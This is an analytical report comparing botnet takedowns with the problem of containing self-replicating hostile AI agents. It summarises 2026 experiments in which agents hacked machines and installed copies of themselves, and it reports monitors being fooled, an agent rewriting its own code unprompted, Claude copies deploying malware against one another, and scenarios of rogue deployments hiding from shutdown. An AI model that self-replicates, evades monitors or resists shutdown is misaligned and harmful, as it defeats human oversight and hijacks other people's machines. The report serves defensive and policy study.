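Bredolab, a loader that appeared in 2008, ended less satisfactorily. On 25 October 2010 Dutch police announced that they had shut down 143 of its control servers. Police in Armenia arrested a suspect at Yerevan airport the next day, according to Securelist's *End of the Line for the Bredolab Botnet?*. In May 2012, RFE/RL reported, an Armenian court sentenced the suspect, a 27-year-old Russian named Georgy Avanesov, to four years in prison.

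But within days of the arrest, other criminals were giving Bredolab's bots instructions. The Register's *Undead Bredolab zombie network lashes out from the grave* (2010) describes active control servers in Kazakhstan and Russia, one delivering a fake antivirus program and the other sending spam. FireEye thought a second group was running them, using either leaked code or bots rented from the main operator.

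Avanesov's arrest could not prevent this because Bredolab's developers had sold the loader and its control panel to others on criminal forums. Securelist thought the botnet was too complex for one operator and noted that police had caught only one suspect. The Internet Governance Project's *Dutch police inflates Bredolab botnet success by factor of ten* (2010) compares the arrest to catching a drug dealer who is soon replaced.

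The same article disputes the police figure of 30 million infected computers. Microsoft's data showed at most 1.5 million in 2009 and 2010, and the Internet Governance Project thought the true number might be about three million. The project suspected that the police had counted changing IP addresses for a month and multiplied by ten. Even three million machines would have been valuable to other criminals.

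Still, the operation was followed by one of the largest lasting reductions recorded in the spam study by Edwards and colleagues. Because the seizure and the arrest happened at almost the same time, that result does not show how much the arrest contributed.

### Mirai

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, routers and video recorders and used them for DDoS attacks. The FBI soon questioned two of its three creators, Paras Jha and Josiah White. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that the creators published the source code a few weeks later to distance themselves from it. If thousands of people had the code, possessing it would no longer identify who wrote it. Dozens of new Mirai botnets soon appeared, and some launched very powerful attacks.

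The investigation had therefore frightened the authors into doing something that made the problem much worse, but it had not stopped them. Between December 2016 and February 2017, Jha and the third author, Dalton Norman, infected more than 100,000 devices with other malware and used them mainly for advertising fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.

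All three pleaded guilty in December 2017. In September 2018, a judge sentenced each to five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution. Their convictions could not take the code out of circulation, and criminals were still building botnets from it in 2026.

But prosecuting the three men brought the FBI a great deal of help. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for Downward Departure Pursuant to U.S.S.G. § 5K1.1* (2018), prosecutors cited this help in asking for an 85% reduction in the men's sentences. Together, the men had worked for the government for more than 1,000 hours. They examined other criminals' code, wrote a program for analysing cryptocurrency keys and helped identify the people behind online nicknames. They offered to meet suspects and secretly record them. During one foreign investigation, they made sure that a suspect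 was using his computer when police came to search his home, which helped police secure important evidence.

They also worked on the aftermath of Kelihos. The FBI's huge sinkhole logs listed victims only by IP address, and the men helped write scripts to sort the data so that internet providers could notify their customers.

Prosecutors were seeking a lighter sentence for the men, so they had reason to stress the men's usefulness. For example, the filing partly credits them with a drop in DDoS attacks over Christmas 2017 but gives no figures. Even so, the list of tasks is specific, and it shows that an arrest can both remove someone from the business and give police help that a seized server can't, such as arranging a meeting with a suspect.

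### Do botnets survive because their leaders are free?

Several botnets, including Emotet, Qakbot and GameOver Zeus, returned while people who had run them were still free. GameOver Zeus's alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, had been indicted but could not be arrested.

Rustock is the main evidence that a takedown can last without an arrest. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Rustock's author. Nobody had claimed the money by July 2021, more than ten years after the takedown, yet the botnet stayed down. Conficker's author stopped of his own accord, but Rodney Joffe, who led the coalition against the worm, still called it "undefeated" and pointed out that police had arrested nobody, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*.

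Operators who stay free can rebuild a botnet, though they may choose not to. Arresting them may still leave behind partners, customers or published code. The Kelihos arrest probably worked so well because the business depended on one man and police took over his bots at the same time. Bredolab had other operators ready to continue, and anyone could use Mirai's published code. This explanation is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish it as a rule.

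### Deterrence and competitors

Levashov's sentence was a weak warning to other criminals. Prosecutors calculated a guideline range of 121 to 151 months, but the judge released him in July 2021 after 33 months in custody, with three years of supervision. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that such sentences reduce deterrence, though he doubted that any hacker in St Petersburg was watching the case and feeling free to carry on. Criminals who stay in Russia may care more about whether anyone can arrest them than about the length of an American sentence.

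The market for booters is better evidence on deterrence because police have made arrests there repeatedly. In December 2018 the authorities announced three arrests and seized 15 domains, and attacks recovered after a few weeks. During a larger round of seizures in December 2022, the United States charged six people and an 18-year-old was arrested in Britain, but the effect on attacks again lasted only weeks. Because the arrests and seizures happened together both times, their effects can't be separated.

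Vu and colleagues suggest that arresting individuals in a crowded criminal market may generally be ineffective because it helps their competitors. The arrested seller's customers move to another seller, who can use the income to expand. The researchers did not test this argument, though it fits what happened to Levashov's customers. Booter operators are also easy to replace, since many started as customers and the work requires little technical skill. Vu and colleagues think police do better to target the infrastructure that many sellers share, such as the large booters that carry out attacks for smaller ones.

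There is some evidence that police action changes individual behaviour. An earlier study of cybercrime forums, which Vu and colleagues summarise, found minor deterrent effects. Some users said they had stopped or changed their habits, while others had moved to different sites.

Police can also exploit criminals' need to trust one another. After they closed AlphaBay, an online drug market, many of its users moved to Hansa, another market, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. Ten years earlier, the FBI had run the servers of a criminal forum, DarkMarket, from its offices in Pittsburgh. Criminals who know of such cases must consider that a new supplier, partner or website may be a front for the police. That suspicion makes it harder to do business, even if nobody on the infiltrated site goes to prison.

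### When a person launched the agent

If someone deliberately released a hostile autonomous agent, arresting that person would stop them from repairing it, paying for its computers or releasing a better version. This could matter a great deal if the agent still depended on the person's accounts. But the arrest would not reduce the agent's abilities, because every replica has a working model or access to one. A bot is of limited use once its operator is in jail because it needs new orders for most purposes, but an agent that sets its own next steps could carry on.

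A cooperative suspect could tell investigators which model the agent uses, what instructions it started with and which accounts it first used. The suspect might also have built in a way to shut the agent down, as PlugX's developers did. This information would be most valuable in the first hours or days. Later, the agent might have changed its passwords, moved to other machines or altered its own instructions, and the person who released it might know little more than the investigators.

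Fear of prison could still discourage people from launching agents, provided they thought police could trace them. After a launch, though, the same fear could lead an operator to publish the agent's instructions and software to hide among its other users, as Mirai's creators did with their code when they drew the FBI's attention. Strangers could use the material straight away if the agent ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

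### When there is nobody to arrest

An agent might also escape its developer's control, or keep running long after the person who launched it has lost contact. Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) considers this case in *AI Replication*, an essay about agents that support themselves through cybercrime. He writes that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers", meaning the numbers that make up a model, and concludes that a society that relies too heavily on arrests to reduce cybercrime will never have a complete defence.

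In October 2024, Rohlf thought autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could yet find and exploit software flaws well enough. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that part of his argument is now weak. His point about deterrence still holds, because an agent has no body or freedom to lose, however capable it is.

Defenders could perhaps deter an agent from attacking certain targets by making shutdown more likely if it did, since an agent that has been shut down can't achieve its goal. But this would work only if the agent knew about the threat and believed it, and it might respond by hiding better instead of doing less harm. The threat would also be weaker than prison is for a person, because an agent with many copies could lose most of them and continue.

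Police also could not persuade such an agent to inform on its partners in return for a lighter sentence. As a rough technical equivalent, Rohlf suggests building models so that other computers can make them identify themselves or limit their own abilities. He acknowledges that criminals could remove these features or use models that never had them.

Investigators could still get evidence from a captured replica. They could examine its files, its instructions and any record of what it had done, much as researchers take malware apart. They could also run copies of it many times in a laboratory under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human suspect. But a copy might behave differently in a laboratory, and it would contain only the information that replica had.

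### Suppliers, hosts and informants

Even an agent with no operator would use services that people own, so the law could put pressure on those people instead. A government could make hosting firms, payment companies or model providers liable for damage if they ignored clear warnings about an agent. The booter market suggests that suppliers' decisions matter. Booters' revenue fell significantly when PayPal closed accounts linked to them in 2017, but the operators switched to cryptocurrency. In 2022 American hosting companies and registrars, including Cloudflare and Namecheap, helped suspend and redirect the seized domains.

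Suppliers' records can also lead to an operator. In a 2018 case against a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service), investigators started with a Cloudflare account and linked it to the operator's Google account. An agent's account might lead only to a stolen identity, but the supplier could still close the account. Liability would help least when an agent runs on hacked computers, whose owners may not know that anything is wrong, or uses an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw after release.

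Governments can also sanction hosting companies that serve criminals, but a company that learns of the sanctions in advance can transfer its equipment to another business. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that news of planned EU sanctions against the hosting company PQHosting and two brothers leaked nearly two weeks before the sanctions took effect in 2025. In that time, the network's assets moved to a new entity controlled by a Dutch company. About a year later, in May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. An AI agent with two weeks' notice could similarly copy itself to another host.

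Rewards might work better if they were offered for locating replicas. Microsoft's rewards in the Conficker and Rustock cases were for information leading to a person's arrest and conviction, and such offers would be useless if no person was responsible. A reward for locating replicas could go to a data centre employee who noticed unexplained activity or a researcher who found stolen computing power. Somebody would have to check the reports quickly, since some would be mistaken or invented, and acting on a false one could disconnect an innocent customer.

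### What an agent without people lacks

An agent with no human partners would also lack some of the protection that botnet operators enjoy. Levashov, for example, was safe until he travelled to Spain. A government may refuse to hand over operators because they are its citizens or because it finds them useful. It would have less reason to protect an agent that nobody in the country controlled and that might attack local companies too. Governments that never cooperate on arrests might therefore help remove replicas, although a government could also decide to keep one for its own use. Replicas in a country that refused to help would still be difficult to reach.

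Criminal businesses also need people to handle money. The two people convicted in the American scareware case connected with Conficker were payment processors, and Levashov's botnets sent spam recruiting "money mules", people who move stolen funds through their own accounts. Rohlf thinks an agent could keep its money in cryptocurrency or with some online financial services, but would find it harder to open an ordinary bank account without identity theft. Cryptocurrency would therefore let an agent handle some of its money without people. If it hired people to do the rest, police would again have somebody to arrest.

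Perhaps most importantly, if defenders removed every replica of an agent that had no human supporters or stored backups, nobody would be left to rebuild it. Levashov, by contrast, lost every bot but bought new ones, because he, his money and his contacts were not on the infected machines.

But each surviving replica of a hostile AI agent could take Levashov's role. If defenders had an independent 99.9% chance of removing each of 1,000 replicas, their chance of removing them all would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A survivor would still need enough computing power and access to new machines to spread again. Defenders would also have to account for copies that were not running, because any criminal who had saved one could restart it and become its operator.

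## How do self-spreading AI agents differ from this malware?

A surviving replica can rebuild a population only if it can break into another machine and install a working copy of itself there. AI agents did both in experiments published in 2026, and some of the copies then spread to more machines the same way. No self-sustaining agent is known to have spread outside a laboratory. The agents in these experiments lacked much of what made botnets vulnerable to takedowns, but they needed far more computing power than ordinary malware does.

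### Copying without breaking in

The first tests of whether AI systems could copy themselves did not require hacking. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves, giving each ten attempts and no detailed instructions. Eleven created a separate, running copy that could do everything the original could. Some of these had as few as 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model (also called its weights). The agent already had access to the target, so it mostly had to copy files and start programs, which language models do well.

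Britain's AI Security Institute divided replication into steps and tested each separately. Seven leading models did well at obtaining computing power from providers but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access. The institute warned that a model might pass every test and still be unable to combine the steps.

### Three hops across three continents

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added a break-in to this kind of test. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs in which an agent on one isolated system received a single instruction to break into a second system, find its login details and install a working AI model there. The second system ran a website with one planted weakness. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

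The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed the largest of the Qwen models instead. The success rates on the first target leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 47 | 19% |
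| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Within nine months, its successor Opus 4.6 did so in four runs out of five. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B is about 22% to 47%, so the table is better evidence of that improvement than of the models' exact order.

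Leaving out refusals also makes some models look more dangerous than they were in practice. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in 7% of all 124. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because rewording the task could get around them and anyone who has the weights can train them out.

The researchers also rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. On the first, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction. It broke into the second server, copied its weights and the software around them, passed on the original instruction and started the copy. That copy attacked the third server and the next one the fourth, each through a different kind of weakness. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment.

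This proves that such a chain can happen but is little evidence of how often one would. If this model succeeded at every hop as often as it did on the first target (33%), it would complete three in a row about once in 27 tries. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each hop had a different target, so the decline does not necessarily mean that copies were less capable than their originals.

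### A worm that writes its own attacks

Palisade's agents each attacked one named target. A month later, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into a whole network with no prior information about it. The network had 33 virtual machines imitating a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Five were meant to have a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large AI models. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

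Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but this worm examined each machine, identified a probable weakness and wrote an attack for it. If the attack failed, the agent revised its plan or moved on. Once it controlled a machine, it installed a copy of itself, which began looking for targets. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to the model on a machine that had one.

The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm found 31.3 of the weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and put working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network's 33 machines. The longest chains reached seven generations. The paper gives the share of machines taken over as 73.8%, but that figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. The share of all 33 machines is 70%.

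Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the agent chose a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out. However, a machine that resisted one copy would later face another. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 90% of the time. In practice, some machines were harder to compromise, and growth slowed once the easy ones were gone.

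The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The agent was given published descriptions of those flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. So an agent can use newly disclosed flaws without a newly trained model.

The worm spread slowly compared with earlier malware. It added about three machines a day, and its growth was at first linear rather than exponential. Even this pace may overstate how fast it would spread without help, since all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the agent set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts.

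Several times, the agent rewrote its own code to get past an obstacle, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The team therefore did not trust the agent's logs and checked every machine directly. The barriers that kept it off the internet were outside the virtual machines, where it could not change them.

### Cheap television boxes

Both experiments needed expensive processors. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked whether an agent could manage without them. They published their results on 12 October 2026 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

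*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 connected off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so an answer of 500 tokens would take 21 minutes. In another test, a model of 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, so unfamiliar devices were not much of an obstacle.

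The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices behind a firewall. A stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because the devices' debugging port required no password. Some real devices are similarly exposed, though. In March 2026, a botnet was spreading to tens of thousands of television boxes through an exposed debugging feature.

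The model that spread was different from the model that ran on the boxes. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, much as the AI Security Institute had warned. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small self-replicating agents possible soon after. This extrapolation does not establish whether such an agent could also find real targets and evade real defences. Even smaller models are further from that level. When Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could operate, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

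### What the tests left out

The researchers planted the weaknesses in the Palisade and Guan experiments. Every machine in Guan's network had at least one, whereas real networks also contain many well-protected machines. Palisade's agents also found login details stored inside the website, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. The agents did not have to search the internet for a suitable server, and the researchers think finding one would probably be the main obstacle for a real agent.

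The machines in both experiments had no antivirus software, no monitoring and no administrator to disconnect a machine that behaved oddly. The agents would be less effective against a competent company than they were in these experiments.

Other choices had the opposite effect, and a criminal would have no reason to make them. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding and left out improvements that would have made it harder to detect. Neither team trained its open-weight models for the task.

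The models are also getting old. Guan's worm used one from 2025, and the newest Claude and GPT models in Palisade's tests date from February and March 2026. Newer models would probably do better, since success rates rose steeply from one Claude generation to the next.

An agent that carries its own weights needs an open-weight model, so progress in those models matters most for this threat. In Palisade's tests, a model that runs on one GPU matched GPT-5.4, which had been released two months earlier.

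### Has an agent spread outside a laboratory?

Fully self-spreading AI agents apparently do not exist yet. According to Saxton, Anthropic's October report includes the sentence "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres either. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year. The October experiments fall far short of that forecast.

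Some real events partly resemble attacks by self-spreading AI agents. Criminals and spies already use agents, and Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign in which a manipulated version of Claude carried out 80–90% of the work. But people directed that campaign, and the model ran on its developer's servers.

Containment has also failed during tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. It later found a fourth, from January, and notified everyone affected. Because these incidents began inside the company's own evaluations, they are evidence that laboratory containment can fail, not that an agent can survive by itself.

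An agent that can spread won't necessarily do so without being told to. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025, although its measure of replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. In a more recent test, however, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting jobs on shared software, and they used self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The researchers designed the conflict, but they modelled it on behaviour that Anthropic says it has seen in real use.

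Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI system escaping. A first case seems more likely to begin with a criminal, who can choose the model, write the instructions and pay for the first server, while an escaping model would first have to get its own weights out.

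### Which weaknesses of botnets do agents share?

Takedowns have exploited four features of botnets, and the tested agents had them only in part.

| Feature | Botnets | Tested agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | The same program on every bot | The same model, but new attacks for each target |
| Predictable meeting points | Servers, generated domains or peer lists | Links between copies in Guan's worm, none needed in Palisade's chain |
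| A shared flaw to patch | Often one or a few | Many, depending on the target |
| A human author who must respond | Days or weeks between versions | New plans during an attack, with no author involved |

Researchers could take one copy of Conficker apart and learn which domains every other copy would try. They can get an agent's model from a captured machine just as easily, but examining it does not reveal the next attack, because the agent writes each attack only when it sees the target. Palisade's copies also differed in how they transferred files and arranged their settings, so a rule that matched one copy might miss the next.

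However, much of an agent stays the same as it spreads. Every hop in the chain across three continents used the same weights and written instruction. Guan's worm needed ready-made tools to install copies of itself, because the model made too many errors without them. With the tools, it installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it took over. Defenders could study and recognise these tools much as they do ordinary malware, at least until the agent rewrote them or models became good enough to do without them.

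Guan's worm had no server belonging to an attacker, and its copies could switch to another GPU machine if one disappeared. But the copies did communicate, to share stolen passwords and to reserve targets so that two copies would not attack the same machine. They all had to follow the same rules for this, as the bots in Sality and ZeroAccess did, so a mistake in those rules would exist on every machine. No one has yet tried to exploit such a mistake in an agent. Palisade's copies gave defenders even less to attack, because each could carry on without contacting any other. A few did download their weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and so relied briefly on an outside company.

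The tested agents could spread through several different weaknesses, so no single fix would have stopped them. One patch protected a Windows machine from the first version of Conficker, but fixing one weakness in Guan's network would have protected only the machines that had it. The agents still needed some weakness, and most of those in the tests were ordinary, such as old software, default passwords and careless settings, so basic security would have stopped many of the attacks. But owners would have to install patches sooner than they did against Conficker, because an agent could use a new flaw within days of its publication.

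The biggest difference may be the speed of adaptation. Conficker's author needed days or weeks to respond to the coalition with a new version, while Guan's worm could try a different approach soon after a failure. But the worm was adapting to fixed obstacles. No experiment included defenders who blocked connections or removed copies, so nobody knows whether an agent would recognize such countermeasures and respond sensibly.

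Having no author can also be a disadvantage for a worm. The model's weights did not change as the worm spread, so a copy could pass on passwords and notes but did not become more skilled. If all the copies shared a serious fault, they would have to detect and repair it themselves, which Sality's human operator failed to do with his protocol.

### What agents need that bots do not

A bot can run on almost any device because it does so little. An agent must carry a model with it, find one or stay connected to one. The weights of the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests came to about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, if nothing else uses the line. Smaller models take less time to send, but Saxton's, at only 768 megabytes, could not keep to a list of three devices.

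Malware could avoid transferring a model by using one already on the victim's computer. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a working prototype that needed no outside servers. Its developer had to give it some help. The method was also limited to powerful workstations and new laptops with AI chips, because most computers had neither a model nor a chip that could run one.

The shortage of suitable processors limits growth. Suppose each copy can attack k suitable machines before defenders remove it, and each attack succeeds with probability p. The number of copies grows only if k × p is greater than 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy would have to find more than three suitable machines, and at the 6% that the larger Qwen achieved on the third target, more than 16. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have GPUs that could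 run these models, though the fraction is growing. An agent could also rent a server for one to two dollars an hour, but it would need money and an account.

Guan's design reduces the problem because one machine with a GPU can run the language model for many machines without one. Five of the 33 machines in the network were meant to do this. The other 28 gave the worm more places to attack from but could not have replaced those five. If the worm lost every GPU it could reach, its copies on the other machines would have no model to use.

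Television boxes are far more plentiful. Kimwolf infected more than two million of them, enough for over 130,000 groups of 15. But Anthropic's boxes were side by side on one network, while Kimwolf's were in homes around the world. Splitting a model among distant homes would make it even slower, because the boxes would have to exchange data for every token. Reuters reports that parts of the replication process could take days on low-powered hardware, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over days, not hours.

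This activity leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs for running models, and network scanning. These should be easy to spot in an office where nobody runs AI models. But a company that trains or hosts models does most of these things every day, and it is also the kind of place that has the GPUs an agent needs. Each of Palisade's replications took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that the researchers cite. In a home, there may be nobody to notice the traces, since many owners would assume that a hot, slow television box was just poorly made.

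## What could a coalition cut off from hostile AI agents?

A hostile agent needs a processor, a model and a network connection, and usually money and accounts as well. Somebody owns or supplies each of these. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls such resources "survival dependencies" and bases his plan for containing an escaped AI system on withdrawing them. His list includes robots, factories and power supplies because he has in mind a system operating worldwide. The agents tested in 2026 needed much less, so defenders have less to cut off.

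Nobody has yet used these measures against an agent spreading outside a laboratory, so the last column gives the speed of the closest botnet cases.

| What the agent needs | Who could withdraw it | Closest takedown lever | Speed in past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model | The company, or a cloud service that resells access | Disconnecting a control server | No close precedent |
| Rented processors | Cloud and hosting companies | Disconnecting a control server | Sometimes under three hours for Trickbot, with a court order in place |
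| Stolen processors | Owners and their internet providers | Cleaning infected machines | About 18 months to halve Conficker infections in the median country |
| Network reach | Network administrators, internet providers, registries | Blocked domains and sinkholes | 83 days until defenders held ten days of Conficker's names |
| Money | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Freezing funds | Unknown |
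| Accounts | The companies that issued them | Suspending domains | Half of the booters that returned after December 2022 needed less than 19 hours |

### When the agent calls a company's model

An agent can copy itself without moving the model it runs on. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. One OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total. An agent with access to its owner's hosting account could rent a small server, install OpenClaw, copy its files there and start a second agent with the same personality and aims. Both would send their queries to a company's model.

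An agent that relies on a company's hosted model is easy to spread but also comparatively easy to stop. It depends on the model much as a bot depends on a command-and-control server, but an honest business runs the model and can close the agent's account without a court order. The agent then can't plan another step until it finds a different model.

Before a company can cut off an agent's access to its language model, it has to recognise the agent, which looks like any other web application that queries a model. The agent could also split a suspicious task into harmless-looking questions, or switch to another supplier. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of recognising and blocking it, the chance that all five would do so is 0.9^5, or 59%. The companies would do better if they told one another what to look for.

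A company that runs a model can read its written reasoning, an advantage that botnet defenders lacked. METR, a research group that assesses dangerous AI abilities, found that the most advanced models relied on this reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it is likely to work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes a test of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. A METR researcher working inside the company disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a company monitoring agents on its own systems rather than millions of customers.

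An agent might also use someone else's account. Guan and colleagues barred their worm from using any keys to commercial models that it could have stolen, but they think a future worm could use them. The model's provider can cancel a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but the customer will lose service until the key is replaced.

Losing access to a leading model is also less of a setback for an agent than it used to be. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An agent could therefore switch to an open model about as capable as the closed models of half a year earlier, if it could find a machine to run it.

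### When the agent runs on rented machines

A cloud company can switch off a rented machine without knowing how the agent on it works. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward if the system stays inside data centres, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. The authorities would first have to find the machines it was using, which the paper warns could be very difficult or even impossible.

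Rental costs also limit how many copies an agent can run. Air and colleagues put the price of renting a machine at $1 to $2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B and $5 to $8 for the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. A thousand machines running the smaller model would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The ransomware attacks linked to Qakbot cost victims about $106,000 a day on average. An agent with that income could rent 2,200 to 4,400 such machines, while Qakbot infected more than 700,000 computers in a year. However, one rented machine could run many copies of the agent.

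Payment companies could make it harder for agents to pay for hosting. Booters lost revenue after PayPal closed their accounts, which is some evidence that this can work. Credit cards are fairly easy to block, but *Personality self-replicators* expects agents to rely mostly on cryptocurrency, and they might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. An agent that uses a company's model also needs so little computing power of its own that a free hosting plan may be enough.

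A provider can shut down only its own machines. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), no party can enforce a shutdown once a population of copies is running across many organisations. The organisation that launched the agent may believe it has switched the agent off while copies keep running elsewhere, and others may still hold it responsible for what those copies do. The providers would have to act together, as the companies that cut all four of Glassworm's channels did. Otherwise the surviving copies could rent replacement machines, much as Trickbot's operators did.

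Some hosting might have no provider that a coalition could ask to cut off an agent. The Moltbunker project advertised a peer-to-peer network on which agents could run and copy themselves without gatekeepers. *Personality self-replicators* said the project was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

Gruetzemacher divides containment measures into three classes by how much they would harm society. Class 0 covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions and cutting network connections. Class 2 extends to power and production, and he reserves it for extreme emergencies. He warns that Class 1 measures are based on the assumption that the agent depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, which may be false if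 it has moved to consumer devices.

### When the agent runs on stolen machines

No supplier can cut off an agent that carries an open-weight model onto hacked computers. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would be irrelevant to stopping a worm like theirs. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that preventing the use of a dangerous model could become effectively impossible if thousands of people have downloaded it and it is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster. Authorities might still stop a leak that had reached only a few people.

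Defenders can still act on the machines and the connections between them. In the worm experiment, the few machines with GPUs would be the best targets, but defenders would have to disable every one that the worm's copies could reach. Surviving copies could attack a cleaned machine again, so, as with Conficker, defenders would have to fix the weakness as well as remove the malware.

Defenders might also be able to exploit the rules that the worm's copies used to reserve targets and share passwords. Because copies skipped machines that others had already taken over, defenders could try to make healthy machines look infected. They could also reserve targets themselves, or plant false passwords that lead to a monitored machine. These tricks would resemble the false peers that defenders gave to Sality's bots. They are untested, and false reservations would not stop copies that work alone, like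 Palisade's.

### Could a large population stay hidden?

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents and thought that shutting down their hidden computing clusters would be impractical. In August 2026, *The Closing Window*, which draws on METR's 2024 work, still said that shutting down such a system "could prove extraordinarily difficult".

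Sceptics reply that the most capable models need several expensive processors working together. Rogue agents would have to compete for these with companies that hold most of the supply and run better models. This is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents could obtain a large share of the world's computing power, but they could survive with far less. Guan and colleagues report that the types of GPU in the worm experiment have shipped in the millions, so a thousand of them would be at most 0.1% of those shipped.

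Sceptics also argue that cloud companies and payment services can police rented computing. This should work better against a large population of agents, because every extra machine adds a bill, more traffic and perhaps a victim who complains. Agents could split into small groups with separate accounts and no contact, so that finding one group would not expose the rest, but the groups could then no longer share passwords or processors. METR's pessimism therefore seems more justified for a small, quiet population than for a large one, though neither side has much data.

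In February and March 2026, METR assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering.

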